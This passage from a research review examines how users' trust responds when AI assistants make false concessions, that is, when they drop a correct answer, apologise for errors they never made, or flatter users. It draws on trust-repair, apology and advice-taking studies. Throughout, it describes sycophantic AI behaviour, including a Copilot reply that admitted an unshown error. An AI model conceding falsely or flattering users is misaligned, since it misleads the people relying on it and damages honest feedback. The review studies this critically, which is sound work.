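Carro told half of each group the correct answer after every question, to find out whether people objected to the agreement itself or only to being misled. Reported trust in the agreeable chatbot fell significantly among people who learned the answers (p = 0.0016). Among those who didn't, the change could easily have been chance (p = 0.26). This suggests, but doesn't establish, that people need to discover the mistakes before they trust an assistant less, because each subgroup had only about 25 people and Carro didn't compare the two changes directly.

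By contrast, comments from people who never saw the answers suggest that users can come to distrust an agreeable chatbot without being told that their own answers were wrong. Of the 16 who had followed the agreeable chatbot on all three questions, 15 described its responses as unreliable or inaccurate. Twelve said this was because it tended to agree with what they believed.

The 29 people who seemed to follow the agreeable chatbot probably didn't really follow it. When a chatbot agrees with someone, relying on it looks the same as refusing to change one's mind. The figure of 29 therefore overstates how many people relied on the agreeable chatbot, and the real gap in reliance was probably wider than 47 to 29.

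Other features of the experiment exaggerate the gap. Carro warns that the customised chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated, and many participants recognised its behaviour as abnormal. Carro also excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, some for not following instructions and some because the agreeable chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. Only the group using that chatbot could lose people to the malfunction, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The chatbots were also 2024 products, and the agreeable one agreed from the start, so the experiment didn't test how users respond when a chatbot reverses its position.

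Jones and colleagues provide better evidence that feedback matters. In the experiment where students received feedback, the assistant that always argued for wrong answers persuaded 56% of the students it contradicted in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For the assistant that always argued for right answers, the share rose from 80% to 95%. Students rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and the always-right one 4.1. Both assistants argued against the students, so the experiment did not test yielding, but it does show that people adjust both their ratings and their behaviour once they can see who was right.

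If nobody ever mentions Venus to the user who thinks Mercury is the hottest planet, the user may not lose any trust in the assistant for conceding. But if a friend later does, the user learns that the assistant had the right answer and gave it up, which looks worse than an ordinary mistake.

### Seeing the switch, and seeing it as a fault

A reversal that looks bad can also reduce users' trust, even if they never learn the right answer. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded one such case in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. In their study, 83 participants discussed whether economic growth helps environmental protection, first with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 and then with a person. One chatbot gave arguments on both sides, one always agreed with the participant, and one always disagreed. Average trust, out of 7, was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot,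 5.17 for the agreeing one and 4.56 for the disagreeing one. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, but both scored significantly higher than the third.

One participant who used the disagreeing chatbot called it unreliable "because it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once." This is the closest example in these experiments of a user reacting to a concession. Song and colleagues attribute such switches to the chatbot's instructions to always oppose the participant, which made it change sides when people changed their minds. The participant still saw the switch as a concession and trusted the chatbot less.

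Only two people complained about switching, and three others found the same chatbot pushy or rigid. These comments are too few to support a strong conclusion, but they show that yielding doesn't always repair the trust an assistant loses by disagreeing. At least one person faulted the chatbot both for disagreeing and for giving in.

Some everyday users feel the same way. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT, including complaints that it accepted users' corrections whether or not they were right, which amounts to making false concessions. One user wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." Only about 1.3% of the discussions raised problems with trust. But people who write about sycophancy have already noticed it, so the figure is a poor guide to how other users feel.

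A user who objects to "Venus" and gets "Mercury" will almost certainly notice the change, but may not mind it. Some users will think the assistant is weak, and others will think they have won the argument. One participant in Sun and Wang's experiment thought it was fine for an AI to adjust its answer as long as the user had "credible and valid arguments". The person who complained about the disagreeing chatbot had only questioned it once.

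How a concession affects users' trust may depend largely on whether they gave a reason for objecting. A user who gave one can take the concession as a response to it, but a user who only asked "Are you sure?" is likely to see it as weakness. Users who gave a bad argument would then trust the assistant more for yielding than users who gave none, even though only the first group was told that a bad argument is good. Researchers could test this easily by keeping the concession the same and varying the objection.

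### A warm manner counts for less in an emergency

Studies of agreeable assistants sometimes measure something closer to politeness than to yielding. In *Who wants to be nagged by AI?* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026), 70 Americans aged 60 to 83 went through illustrated scenes with recorded speech, where Robin, a fictional voice assistant, gave a reminder or a warning and then explained why. Robin was warm and considerate for half of the participants and much less so for the other half.

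Participants gave the warm Robin a median trust score of 3.75 out of 5, and the less agreeable one 3.35. The median reliance scores were 3.85 and 3.45. Participants also found the warm Robin more likeable, but no more intelligent. The questionnaire measured reliance by asking about imagined situations, so the scores don't show how people would respond to a real alarm.

In routine reminders, the warm version scored higher on every measure except intelligence. In emergencies, such as a safety hazard in the home, people found it more likeable and empathetic and were more willing to adopt it, but its advantages in trust, reliance and satisfaction were not significant. Warmth also helped with nearly everything when Robin explained itself by referring to past conversations, but made no significant difference to reliance or satisfaction when it pointed to sensor readings from the home.

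Mathur and colleagues suggest that clarity may matter more than warmth when the stakes are high. That is plausible, but they compared the two versions within each setting and didn't test whether the advantage was smaller in emergencies. With 35 people per version, an effect can easily be significant in one setting and fall just short of significance in the other.

The less agreeable Robin also seemed rude to participants, who complained of "unnecessary digs", and more agreeable participants trusted it less. Its rudeness may have contributed as much to the difference in trust as the other version's kindness. Neither version changed a position, and nobody objected to anything Robin said, so the results support only a guess about false concessions. When the question is about a medicine dose rather than a planet, people may more readily forgive an assistant for being brusque and may be less charmed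 when it gives way.

An assistant can also be agreeable in manner while keeping its position. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. The full experiment had 616 participants, including a control group that only recorded its views. The researchers instructed the model to maintain in some conversations that feminism has not gone far enough, and in others that it has gone too far. Both versions moved people towards the assigned position. Yet an AI judge rated about 87% of these conversations sycophantic, meaning that the model praised the participant or softened its disagreement so much that the participant's view went effectively unchallenged.

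People who had sycophantic conversations felt that the model was more aligned with them, enjoyed the conversation more, and found it more persuasive, but their opinions moved no further than other people's. The comparison is weak because the researchers didn't assign sycophancy at random and only about one conversation in ten lacked it. Still, it fits the suspicion that tone explains some of the low ratings of the objective persona. People can apparently feel that an assistant is on their side without it giving up its position.

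### People don't always act on the trust they report

In the experiment by Song and colleagues, people trusted the disagreeing chatbot least, but it changed their minds most often. After talking to it, 59% of participants had shifted their stance, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the agreeing one. The difference from the balanced chatbot was statistically significant, while the difference from the agreeing one narrowly wasn't. Participants praised the disagreeing chatbot's reasoning despite trusting it less.

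Frantzi and colleagues found the reverse: sycophantic conversations felt more persuasive but did not change opinions more. Students' ratings also didn't match their behaviour in a study by Jones and colleagues, which tested an assistant with a mixed record alongside assistants that were always right or always wrong. The mixed assistant's success in persuading students fell from 77% to 54% over four conversations, but students still rated its reliability 3.9 out of 7, almost the same as that of the assistant that was always right.

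So users might give higher questionnaire ratings to the assistant that yields, even if the firm one does more to correct them. A user who is told politely but plainly that the answer is still Venus may leave annoyed and rate the assistant lower for respect and trust, but answer correctly the next time the question comes up. Tuning the assistant to please that user would train it to make false concessions.

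How much trust an assistant loses by holding firm probably also depends on how much it disagrees. In the economic growth experiment, participants trusted the balanced chatbot no less than the one that always agreed, and only constant opposition reduced trust. An honest assistant can't offer a balanced view on whether Mercury is the hottest planet, because there is no case for Mercury. But it has to dispute only that one fact, whereas the opposing chatbot disputed everything the participant said for five to ten rounds. The opposing chatbot's loss of nearly a point of trust is therefore probably close to the worst case for a polite correction.

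A project at the University of Amsterdam comes closer to making the missing comparison. *Medicine or Mirror?* (Shi, 2026) describes a plan to randomly assign people to live conversations with four health chatbots, some of which hold their ground when users push back. Shi wants to know whether people see such a chatbot as more independent, whether that makes them trust it as a source of health knowledge, and whether it helps if the chatbot is also empathetic. No results appear to be public yet. Health questions often have right answers and can carry high stakes, and existing evidence suggests that users should find yielding less appealing under those conditions.

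## What does apologising for an error that was not made do to trust?

An assistant that abandons a correct answer often also apologises for an error it never made. Many experiments have tested whether apologies win back trust, but in nearly all of them the person, robot or chatbot really was at fault. One exception is a 2004 study of a job applicant, who in some versions apologised for a mistake that an investigation later showed she hadn't made. Its results suggest that a false admission can reduce trust very little or a great deal, depending on whether people see the matter as one of competence or honesty.

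### How a trust-repair experiment works

To study trust repair, researchers let people form trust in a partner, break it with an error or an accusation, have the partner respond, and then measure trust again. Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, lists four common responses. An apology expresses regret, a denial rejects the blame or shifts it to someone else, an explanation gives the reason for what happened, and a promise commits the partner to doing better. Researchers also separate three sides of trustworthiness: ability (how competent the partner seems), integrity (how honest and principled it seems) and benevolence (how unselfish it seems).

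One way to express the result is as the share of lost trust that the response wins back:

repair = (trust after response − trust after error) / (trust before error − trust after error)

If trust falls from 6 to 3 and then rises to 5, the repair is 2/3 of the loss. A response can therefore restore much more trust than silence does and still leave trust below where it started.

### Why admitting fault can cost trust

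Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to act as a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter said the candidate had been accused in her last job of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. The accusation was either that she didn't know the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence) or that she had done it on purpose (a failure of integrity). The recruiter had no proof that the accusation was true or false. The candidate then either took responsibility, apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied everything and blamed office politics.

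A separate group of 71 students rated the candidate just before and just after the accusation, so we can estimate how much of the lost trust each response won back. The ratings are out of 7, and the percentages show the estimated repair:

| Accusation | Response | Perceived integrity | Willingness to hire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Didn't know the rules | Apology | 5.32 (100%) | 4.56 (64%) |
| Didn't know the rules | Denial | 4.27 (42%) | 4.22 (48%) |
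| Broke the rules on purpose | Apology | 2.73 (20%) | 3.57 (55%) |
| Broke the rules on purpose | Denial | 4.39 (76%) | 4.45 (86%) |

These percentages are rough because different people gave the before and after ratings. The candidate always responded in some way, so we can't tell how much trust would have recovered if she had said nothing.

Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by two opposite effects of an apology. It confirms guilt, which lowers trust, and it signals an intention to do better, which raises trust. Confirming guilt does little damage after a failure of competence, because people know that capable workers sometimes make mistakes. It does a lot of damage after a failure of integrity, because people assume that honest workers never cheat and so treat one dishonest act as proof that the person is dishonest. Fuoli notes that specialists in crisis communication have generally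 considered an apology the best way to restore a company's image, whereas experiments on trust between individuals find that denial works better against accusations of deliberate abuse.

The candidate looked more honest when she apologised for incompetence than when she denied the accusation, but hardly more competent, with ratings of 4.56 and 4.46 respectively. An assistant that apologises for a supposed factual error may likewise seem honest without seeming any more accurate.

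An apology that leaves out the admission can also avoid the damage that admitting fault does to trust. In *Lying About Lying* (2023), an experiment at Georgia Tech, Rogers, Webber and Howard had people drive a simulated car to a hospital while a robot assistant falsely warned them of police ahead. The drivers then learned that there had been no police. None of the robot's replies fully restored trust, but a plain "I am sorry" did better than apologies that admitted the deception. A driver who hears only "sorry" can still suppose that the robot made an honest mistake. The usual chatbot apology "for the confusion" is just as vague about what went wrong.

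### Robots that keep making mistakes

Robots' apologies have had mixed success in repairing trust. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they didn't. According to Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, Esterwood's later meta-analysis of 22 studies of robot trust repair also found that apologies didn't always work.

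Repeated errors make trust harder to repair. Esterwood built a virtual warehouse where a person and a robot process ten boxes together. The robot picks out boxes, the person checks each serial number against a display, and the team gains a point for each correct box it processes and loses one for each incorrect box. After the robot had presented the wrong box three times, none of its apologies, explanations, promises or denials had fully restored people's view of its ability or integrity. Denials were the least effective, and the other three worked about equally well.

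That experiment measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so it can't show when the damage happened. Another experiment with the same four responses measured trust after each error, and the responses made a significant difference only after the second error. *When Robots Say No* (2025) adds that the robot may have erred again before trust had time to recover. People who have given up on a robot may not notice if it improves. Robert, quoted by the University of Michigan's School of Information (UMSI), said that people may start to work around the robot.

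*The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that a robot could repair trust by denying its mistake, justifying it or promising to improve. But in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation, whether the robot had failed in competence or in integrity.

These results are a poor guide to how people respond to an assistant that stands by a correct answer. A robot that denies presenting the wrong box contradicts what the person can see, whereas an assistant that stands by its answer of Venus is telling the truth. Users may still think both are refusing to admit a mistake.

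### Who takes the blame

People generally prefer a machine that blames itself. In a 2010 experiment by Groom and colleagues, participants taught a robot their preferences, and the robot then blamed its poor results on itself, on them or on the team. Participants reacted badly when it blamed them and liked it best when it blamed itself. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports evidence that a robot can build more trust by apologising and accepting blame than by denying it, and that denial can be worse than not trying to repair trust.

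*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), however, cites earlier work in which humanlike agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, while machinelike agents regained more by blaming their surroundings. Most users probably see a chatbot that converses fluently and says "I" as humanlike, which would favour self-blame.

Even a vague admission of failure can improve how people rate a robot. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve picture puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times, by freezing, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. Sometimes the robot carried on as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it said "Something might have gone wrong with me" and apologised for any trouble. At other times it named the failure, apologised and, unless it had frozen, fixed the problem. People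 rated the robot higher when it gave either response than when it ignored the failure. The specific response combined an explanation with a repair, so either could have raised the ratings, but the vague response raised them without a repair.

In a false concession, the assistant blames itself for the user's mistake. No participant in these experiments received such an apology, but the general preference suggests a user would welcome it, especially since the alternative is being told they are wrong.

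### Apologies and corrections from chatbots

Ashktorab and colleagues tested what a chatbot's apology should contain. In their scenarios, a fictional user called Alice caught a chatbot giving a wrong reservation time, citing an article that didn't exist, or suggesting stereotypically female careers. The 162 participants compared pairs of replies, which all gave the same correct fix but differed in the apology: a bare one ("I'm sorry"), an empathic one that acknowledged the harm to Alice, or an explanatory one that gave the cause of the mistake.

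Overall, people liked explanatory apologies most and bare ones least. When the chatbot gave a wrong reservation time, the case most like a question about planets, they preferred explanatory apologies to empathetic ones, and both to bare ones. When it made a sexist suggestion, they preferred empathetic apologies, partly because some people took the explanation for an excuse. When it invented an article, no type was significantly more popular than another. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation itself. Participants were also more willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after the wrong reservation time than after the sexist suggestion or the invented article.

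The study measured which apology people liked but didn't measure trust before and after it, and participants couldn't choose a reply with no apology. People most liked apologies that explained the mistake, but an assistant that wasn't wrong has no mistake to explain. To give an explanation, it has to invent a mistake, such as overlooking how close Mercury is to the Sun. The invented explanation may make the false apology more convincing.

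Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, come closer to measuring trust. They recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then stated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew itself, from a web page or from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry. These were the average results, all on seven-point scales:

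| Who corrected Drew | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the myth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |

All three corrections reduced belief about equally, but people rated the chatbot, Drew, roughly 0.8 points higher when it corrected itself. Participants said that this made Drew seem honest. One wrote that Drew's willingness to correct its statements "makes him appear more honest". Some also took it as a sign that the chatbot was learning.

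Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility, but their design can't establish that. They measured credibility once, after the correction, and had no group in which the error went uncorrected. Self-correction may therefore have preserved credibility, raised it or only reduced the loss. The comparison does show that credibility depends on who reveals the mistake.

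People who had told Drew more about themselves also changed their beliefs more when Drew corrected itself, but not when the correction came from another source. If this holds, users who feel close to a chatbot may also be especially ready to accept its false corrections. However, the evidence is only a correlation of 0.38 in a group of about 33 people.

### When the apology introduces the error

In the robot and chatbot studies, the correction leads towards the truth. Alice gets the right reservation time, and Drew's users learn that spinach isn't especially rich in iron. In a false concession, the assistant gives the right answer first, then apologises and replaces it with a wrong one. The user who believes the answer is Mercury can't tell this from a real correction, because in both cases the assistant seems to have noticed a mistake and fixed it.

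When an assistant apologises for an error it didn't make, almost every part of the apology is false. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve components that can make apologies effective, including accepting responsibility, explaining what happened and offering a repair. The assistant accepts responsibility for something it didn't do, explains an error that never occurred, and "repairs" it by replacing the correct answer, Venus, with Mercury. Harland and colleagues also point out that people use apologies to work out what went wrong and to adjust how far they trust the offender. The user will wrongly conclude that the assistant is weak on planets and that their own knowledge is sound.

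In *Chatbot apologies*, the philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) observe that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user expresses a grievance, even a groundless one. They argue that an apology from a person who behaved this way would have no real meaning. A chatbot would be more informative if it declined to apologise when it had made no mistake, just as a concession means more from an assistant that doesn't concede to everyone.

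Magnus and colleagues give an example from October 2024 in which a user began a conversation by telling Microsoft Copilot that one of its recent answers had been wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and offered to look into the topic and give "the correct information this time". By saying "this time", Copilot accepted that it had given wrong information before, although nothing in the conversation showed that it had. Saying it was sorry to hear about the loss would not, on its own, have admitted an error.

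The closest evidence about people is of limited use here because it concerns expressions of regret, not admissions of error. In *I'm Sorry About the Rain!* (2014), Brooks, Dai and Schweitzer studied superfluous apologies, in which someone expresses regret for circumstances that they plainly didn't cause. On a rainy day, a man at a train station asked strangers to lend him a phone. The share who agreed rose from 9% when he simply asked to 47% when he first said he was sorry about the rain. The apology apparently made him seem considerate, and therefore safer to trust.

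Nobody at the station thought the man had caused the rain, so his apology expressed sympathy without giving anyone a false belief. An assistant that apologises for having said Venus admits fault, and the user believes the admission. The rain experiment is therefore evidence only about the effect of the sympathy in a false concession. It applies better to an assistant that apologises for the confusion but keeps its answer, and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* found that the claim stayed the same in most of the apologies in its sample.

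### A false admission that people later discovered

Kim and colleagues tested false admissions almost in passing, in a second experiment with 444 students. It repeated the filmed interview but added a memo at the end, in which a state accounting board had investigated the candidate and found her either guilty or innocent. A candidate who apologised and then turned out to be innocent had admitted to something she hadn't done. The average ratings, again out of 7, were:

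| Accusation and ruling | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incompetence, guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Incompetence, innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Dishonesty, guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Dishonesty, innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

On average, innocent candidates kept more trust by denying the accusation than by apologising, as Kim and colleagues conclude, but almost all of the difference came from accusations of dishonesty. In those cases, a false apology lowered the candidate's perceived integrity by 1.9 points and willingness to hire them by 1.3 points. Falsely admitting to incompetence made so little difference that chance could easily explain it, and if anything made the candidate seem slightly more honest.

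It is hard to understand why someone would admit to a deliberate offence they hadn't committed, which may be why the admission aroused suspicion. A false admission of incompetence has more innocent explanations. The candidate might have misremembered the tax return or been too hard on herself.

### If the user never learns the truth

A user who still believes the answer is Mercury thinks the assistant made a factual mistake. The closest case in the table is the candidate whom the board found guilty of incompetence. Her integrity rating was much higher when she apologised (4.60) than when she did not (2.62). This suggests that users who never learn the truth will trust an assistant more if it apologises than if it flatly refuses to. No experiment has tested this with false concessions.

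The gap is probably smaller than two points for an AI assistant. Participants had an official ruling that the candidate was guilty, and her denial was a lie that blamed her colleagues. The user has only their own conviction that the assistant is wrong, and an assistant that keeps its answer can explain Venus's atmosphere. Some users will then accept that the answer is Venus and no longer think the assistant made an error.

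It is harder to say whether the apology leaves trust higher or lower than before the conversation. Sen and Lee cite earlier research in which people saw agents that corrected their own errors as more humanlike and capable than agents that made none. If this extends to false concessions, users might trust an assistant more after it abandons a right answer than if they had never objected. But the robot studies suggest that attempts to repair trust often don't fully restore it, and trust may fall further if the assistant first stated the mistake confidently. The job applicant's ratings suggest that a user could think the assistant more honest but less able, in which case a questionnaire that averaged the two might show no change.

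The user might then rely on the assistant in an unhelpful way, discounting its later disagreements and taking its agreement more seriously because it seems honest. This is also untested.

Repeated false apologies would probably damage trust further, because each time a user wrongly objects and gets an apology, they count another error against the assistant, although its answer was right. A promise to be more careful would add to the problem. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which trust fell further when a robot broke a promise to improve than when it had offered no response to its first failure. If an assistant makes such a promise after a false concession, any later correct answer that the user disputes could look like a broken promise.

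### If the user finds out

Suppose the user later reads in an encyclopedia that Venus is the hottest planet. They now know the assistant was right and apologised anyway. If they still see this as a matter of competence, the job applicant's case suggests they will hardly mind the apology. They may even think better of the assistant's knowledge, since its first answer was correct. If they decide it said whatever would please them, the case looks more like dishonesty, and their trust could fall sharply.

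How the user explains the reversal should therefore have a large effect on trust. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that when a human or robot partner explained a failure as an error, every aspect of trustworthiness recovered. When the partner explained it as a choice, perceived ability recovered, but benevolence and integrity didn't. A user would see the reversal as an error if they thought the assistant got muddled, and as a choice if they thought it gave in to please them. It is unknown which explanation users prefer, and this may depend on how much they know about chatbots.

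Even the milder prediction may underestimate how much trust the assistant loses. The candidate's false apology for incompetence did not harm the people judging her, and learning that she was innocent was good news for the firm. The assistant's false apology, however, left the user with a wrong answer, which they may have repeated to a friend or written in an exam. The user also learns that they were wrong, and might blame the assistant for encouraging them or judge it less harshly because they made the mistake first.

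Trust may also depend on who reveals the mistake. Drew's ratings were lower when someone else exposed its mistake, and a participant who had heard the truth from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" an intention to lie. A courteous apology could look equally manipulative once the user learns there was no error. Users might judge the assistant less harshly if it took back the concession before they heard the truth elsewhere. Sen and Lee's experiment supports this only indirectly, because Drew had never told anyone the right answer before giving the wrong one.

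A user who complains about a false apology will probably get another apology. This one is for something the assistant did do wrong, but it may be worded much like the first. A user who remembers the first apology has good reason to discount the second, so it should repair less trust than an apology from an assistant that had simply made a mistake. Nobody seems to have compared the two cases.

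## Can users learn that an assistant's agreement is unreliable?

A user who never looks up which planet is hottest won't discover that the assistant gave up a right answer, so they have to judge its reliability some other way. People often judge an adviser by how often it agrees with answers they already feel sure of. This works fairly well when the adviser answers independently, but not when it changes its answer to match the user's.

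### Agreement as a substitute for checking

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, call this method the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. Someone who is certain of an answer can be equally certain that an adviser who disagrees is wrong, so the disagreement counts heavily against the adviser, but it counts for little if the person was guessing.

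Even a simple count of agreements carries some information. Suppose a person gets a share a of two-choice questions right and an adviser, answering independently, gets a share b right. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. Judging by agreement, the person would rank the two advisers correctly but underestimate the accuracy of both.

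Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people judge advisers this way. Participants glimpsed two boxes of dots, chose the one with more dots, and said how sure they were. A virtual adviser then gave its opinion, and participants could revise their answer. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the rest got no feedback on individual answers.

In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' answers were independent of the participants'. Accurate advisers influenced people more than inaccurate ones, even without feedback. In the second experiment, with another 46 people, some advisers were accurate but often disagreed with participants, while others were inaccurate but usually agreed. Without feedback, participants rated the agreeable advisers as more competent. Accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings, but it had a small effect on how much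 the advice influenced participants. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but agreement still counted somewhat in an adviser's favor.

In the third experiment, the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, differing only in when they agreed. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser that agreed more often when they felt sure. With feedback, they preferred the one that agreed more often when they felt unsure, which was also more informative. The evidence for the preference without feedback is weaker, because only one of its two comparisons was clearly significant.

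### How an assistant that always concedes would score

Suppose a user and an assistant answer 100 two-choice questions. The user gets 70 right, the assistant's first answers are right on 80, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 62 questions. On the other 38, the assistant is right about 24 and the user about 14. The user objects to all 38 answers, and the assistant either holds firm or concedes every time:

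| | Holds firm | Always concedes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers that agree with the user | 62 | 100 |
| Final answers that are right | 80 | 70 |

Conceding makes the assistant less accurate but gives it a perfect score for agreement. It would get the same score if its first answers were right only 60 times, or if it had chosen them by tossing a coin, because its final answers are the user's own. Weighting agreement by the user's confidence doesn't help, because people probably object most when they feel sure, and the heuristic counts those questions most heavily.

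A user who remembers the first answers might draw a worse conclusion, that challenging the assistant makes it more accurate. If they take every concession as an admission of error, the assistant seems to get 62 of 100 answers right at first and all 100 after a challenge, so they would learn to argue with it more often. In fact, the challenges reduced the number of correct answers from 80 to 70.

### The same habit with machine advice

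People also judge machines by how often the machines agree with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 crowdworkers to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again. After each prediction, a model gave its own. In the first 20 cases, which people tend to feel sure about, the model matched the majority's prediction 40%, 70% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. It was right 70% of the time in every group.

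All three groups then received identical advice on ten cases that people tend to feel unsure about. Those whose model had agreed with them most were more likely to switch to its answer than those whose model had agreed least, whether the model was right or wrong. They also thought the model was more accurate, competent and reliable.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 cases that the model had been right 50% or 80% of the time. People then relied more on the model with 80% accuracy, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant overall effect. Publishing an assistant's accuracy may not be enough, though, because accuracy scores usually describe first answers. In the example above, the assistant would be labeled "80% accurate", but the user who argued would end up with answers that were 70% accurate. That user would need to know how often the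 assistant abandons right answers.

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found that agreement affected reliance much less. The study's 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, and an algorithm agreed with them on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. More agreement barely changed how much they relied on it. This may be because participants felt less sure about the hard cases, so they learned little from the algorithm's agreement. The researchers also told all participants that the algorithm was well calibrated, which may have mattered more to them than agreement, as the accuracy figures did in Lu and Yin's experiment.

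Agreement did affect participants' confidence in their own predictions. Without feedback, those whose algorithm agreed with them on five of the hard cases were 0.38 points more confident, on a five-point scale, than those whose algorithm agreed on one. With feedback, Fogliato and colleagues detected no such effect. A false concession might likewise convince a user that they know a lot about planets without improving their opinion of the assistant.

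### Can people learn from an adviser's record?

The most direct evidence on learning comes from Jones and colleagues, who ran four experiments in which people talked to the same adviser five times. The AI advisers argued for assigned answers and did not make false concessions, so the experiments show whether people notice that an adviser is often wrong, but not whether they notice that it gives in too easily.

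The first four conversations established the adviser's record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer every time, a mixed one did so twice, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The last three columns show how many people it persuaded:

| Experiment and adviser | People | Last question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
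| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, AI | 123 | One they felt unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | 128 | One they felt unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | 106 | Their surest right answer | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | 97 | Their surest right answer | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI | 140 | One they felt sure of | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | 123 | One they felt sure of | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

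Participants who were shown the right answer after each conversation followed helpful AI advisers more than unhelpful ones. Without this feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The third experiment gives the clearest comparison because it assigned feedback at random, whereas the first two took place at different times.

Even with feedback, people learned imperfectly. In the first experiment, 61% of participants accepted the unhelpful adviser's fifth answer just after seeing it get four in a row wrong. Some would have switched answers anyway, since they were close to guessing, but the researchers estimated the average chance of that at about 40%.

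The study's design probably explains why these participants learned so little without feedback, when Pescetelli and Yeung's had learned something about accuracy. Jones and colleagues also suggest this explanation. In the first four conversations, every adviser agreed with two of the participant's confident answers and disagreed with two, so anyone judging advisers by agreement would have rated them all the same. An assistant that always conceded would be even harder to catch, because people who judge by agreement would rate it above an honest one.

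Participants without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the second experiment, they rated the frequency of the helpful adviser's errors 3.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for both the mixed and unhelpful advisers, but they followed all three about equally. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, false arguments persuaded 48% of the people they contradicted, and true arguments persuaded 81%. But resisting false arguments didn't make people more sceptical of the unhelpful adviser in the fifth conversation. A user might similarly doubt one concession and still believe the next.

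These experiments used short conversations in a single session and did not pay participants for accuracy, and the first three included only students. People might learn more over months of use if they sometimes find out whether they or the assistant was right.

### AI advisers compared with people

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, other participants who argued for assigned answers. After all five conversations, people had sided with the AI in 83% of cases and with the human in 65%. In the first conversation, the AI already persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, compared with 50% for the humans. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls when people see its mistakes.

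A good record helped the AI but made little difference for human advisers. One likely reason is that they often defended right answers badly. When they argued for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One human adviser said that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Mistakes like this may have reduced the credit they got for being right.

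Advisers were only somewhat more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. On the last question in the fourth experiment, humans persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. The AI persuaded 78% and 63% respectively, a gap that could be due to chance. Across all four experiments, true arguments from an AI were about 17 points more persuasive than false ones when people were 90% sure of their own answer, but only about 1 point more persuasive when they were 50% sure.

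Of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that many people get wrong, so this share would be lower for everyday questions. But mistakes like the one about Mercury are also common, and on such questions people can't learn much about an adviser's accuracy from whether it agrees with their confident answers.

The paper's statistical model predicts that an AI arguing for the truth would persuade about 77% of people who were 90% sure of a wrong answer. The AI had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary assistant might do worse. Still, an assistant that concedes to such a person may be giving up a good chance to correct them.

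Flattery was linked to persuasion even in the adviser's first message. An AI that flattered the participant in that message had about 2.5 times the odds of persuading them, after Jones and colleagues accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. This makes it less likely that the advisers were just flattering people who were already changing their minds. The AI advisers also flattered people more when they agreed with them.

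### When the advisers did concede

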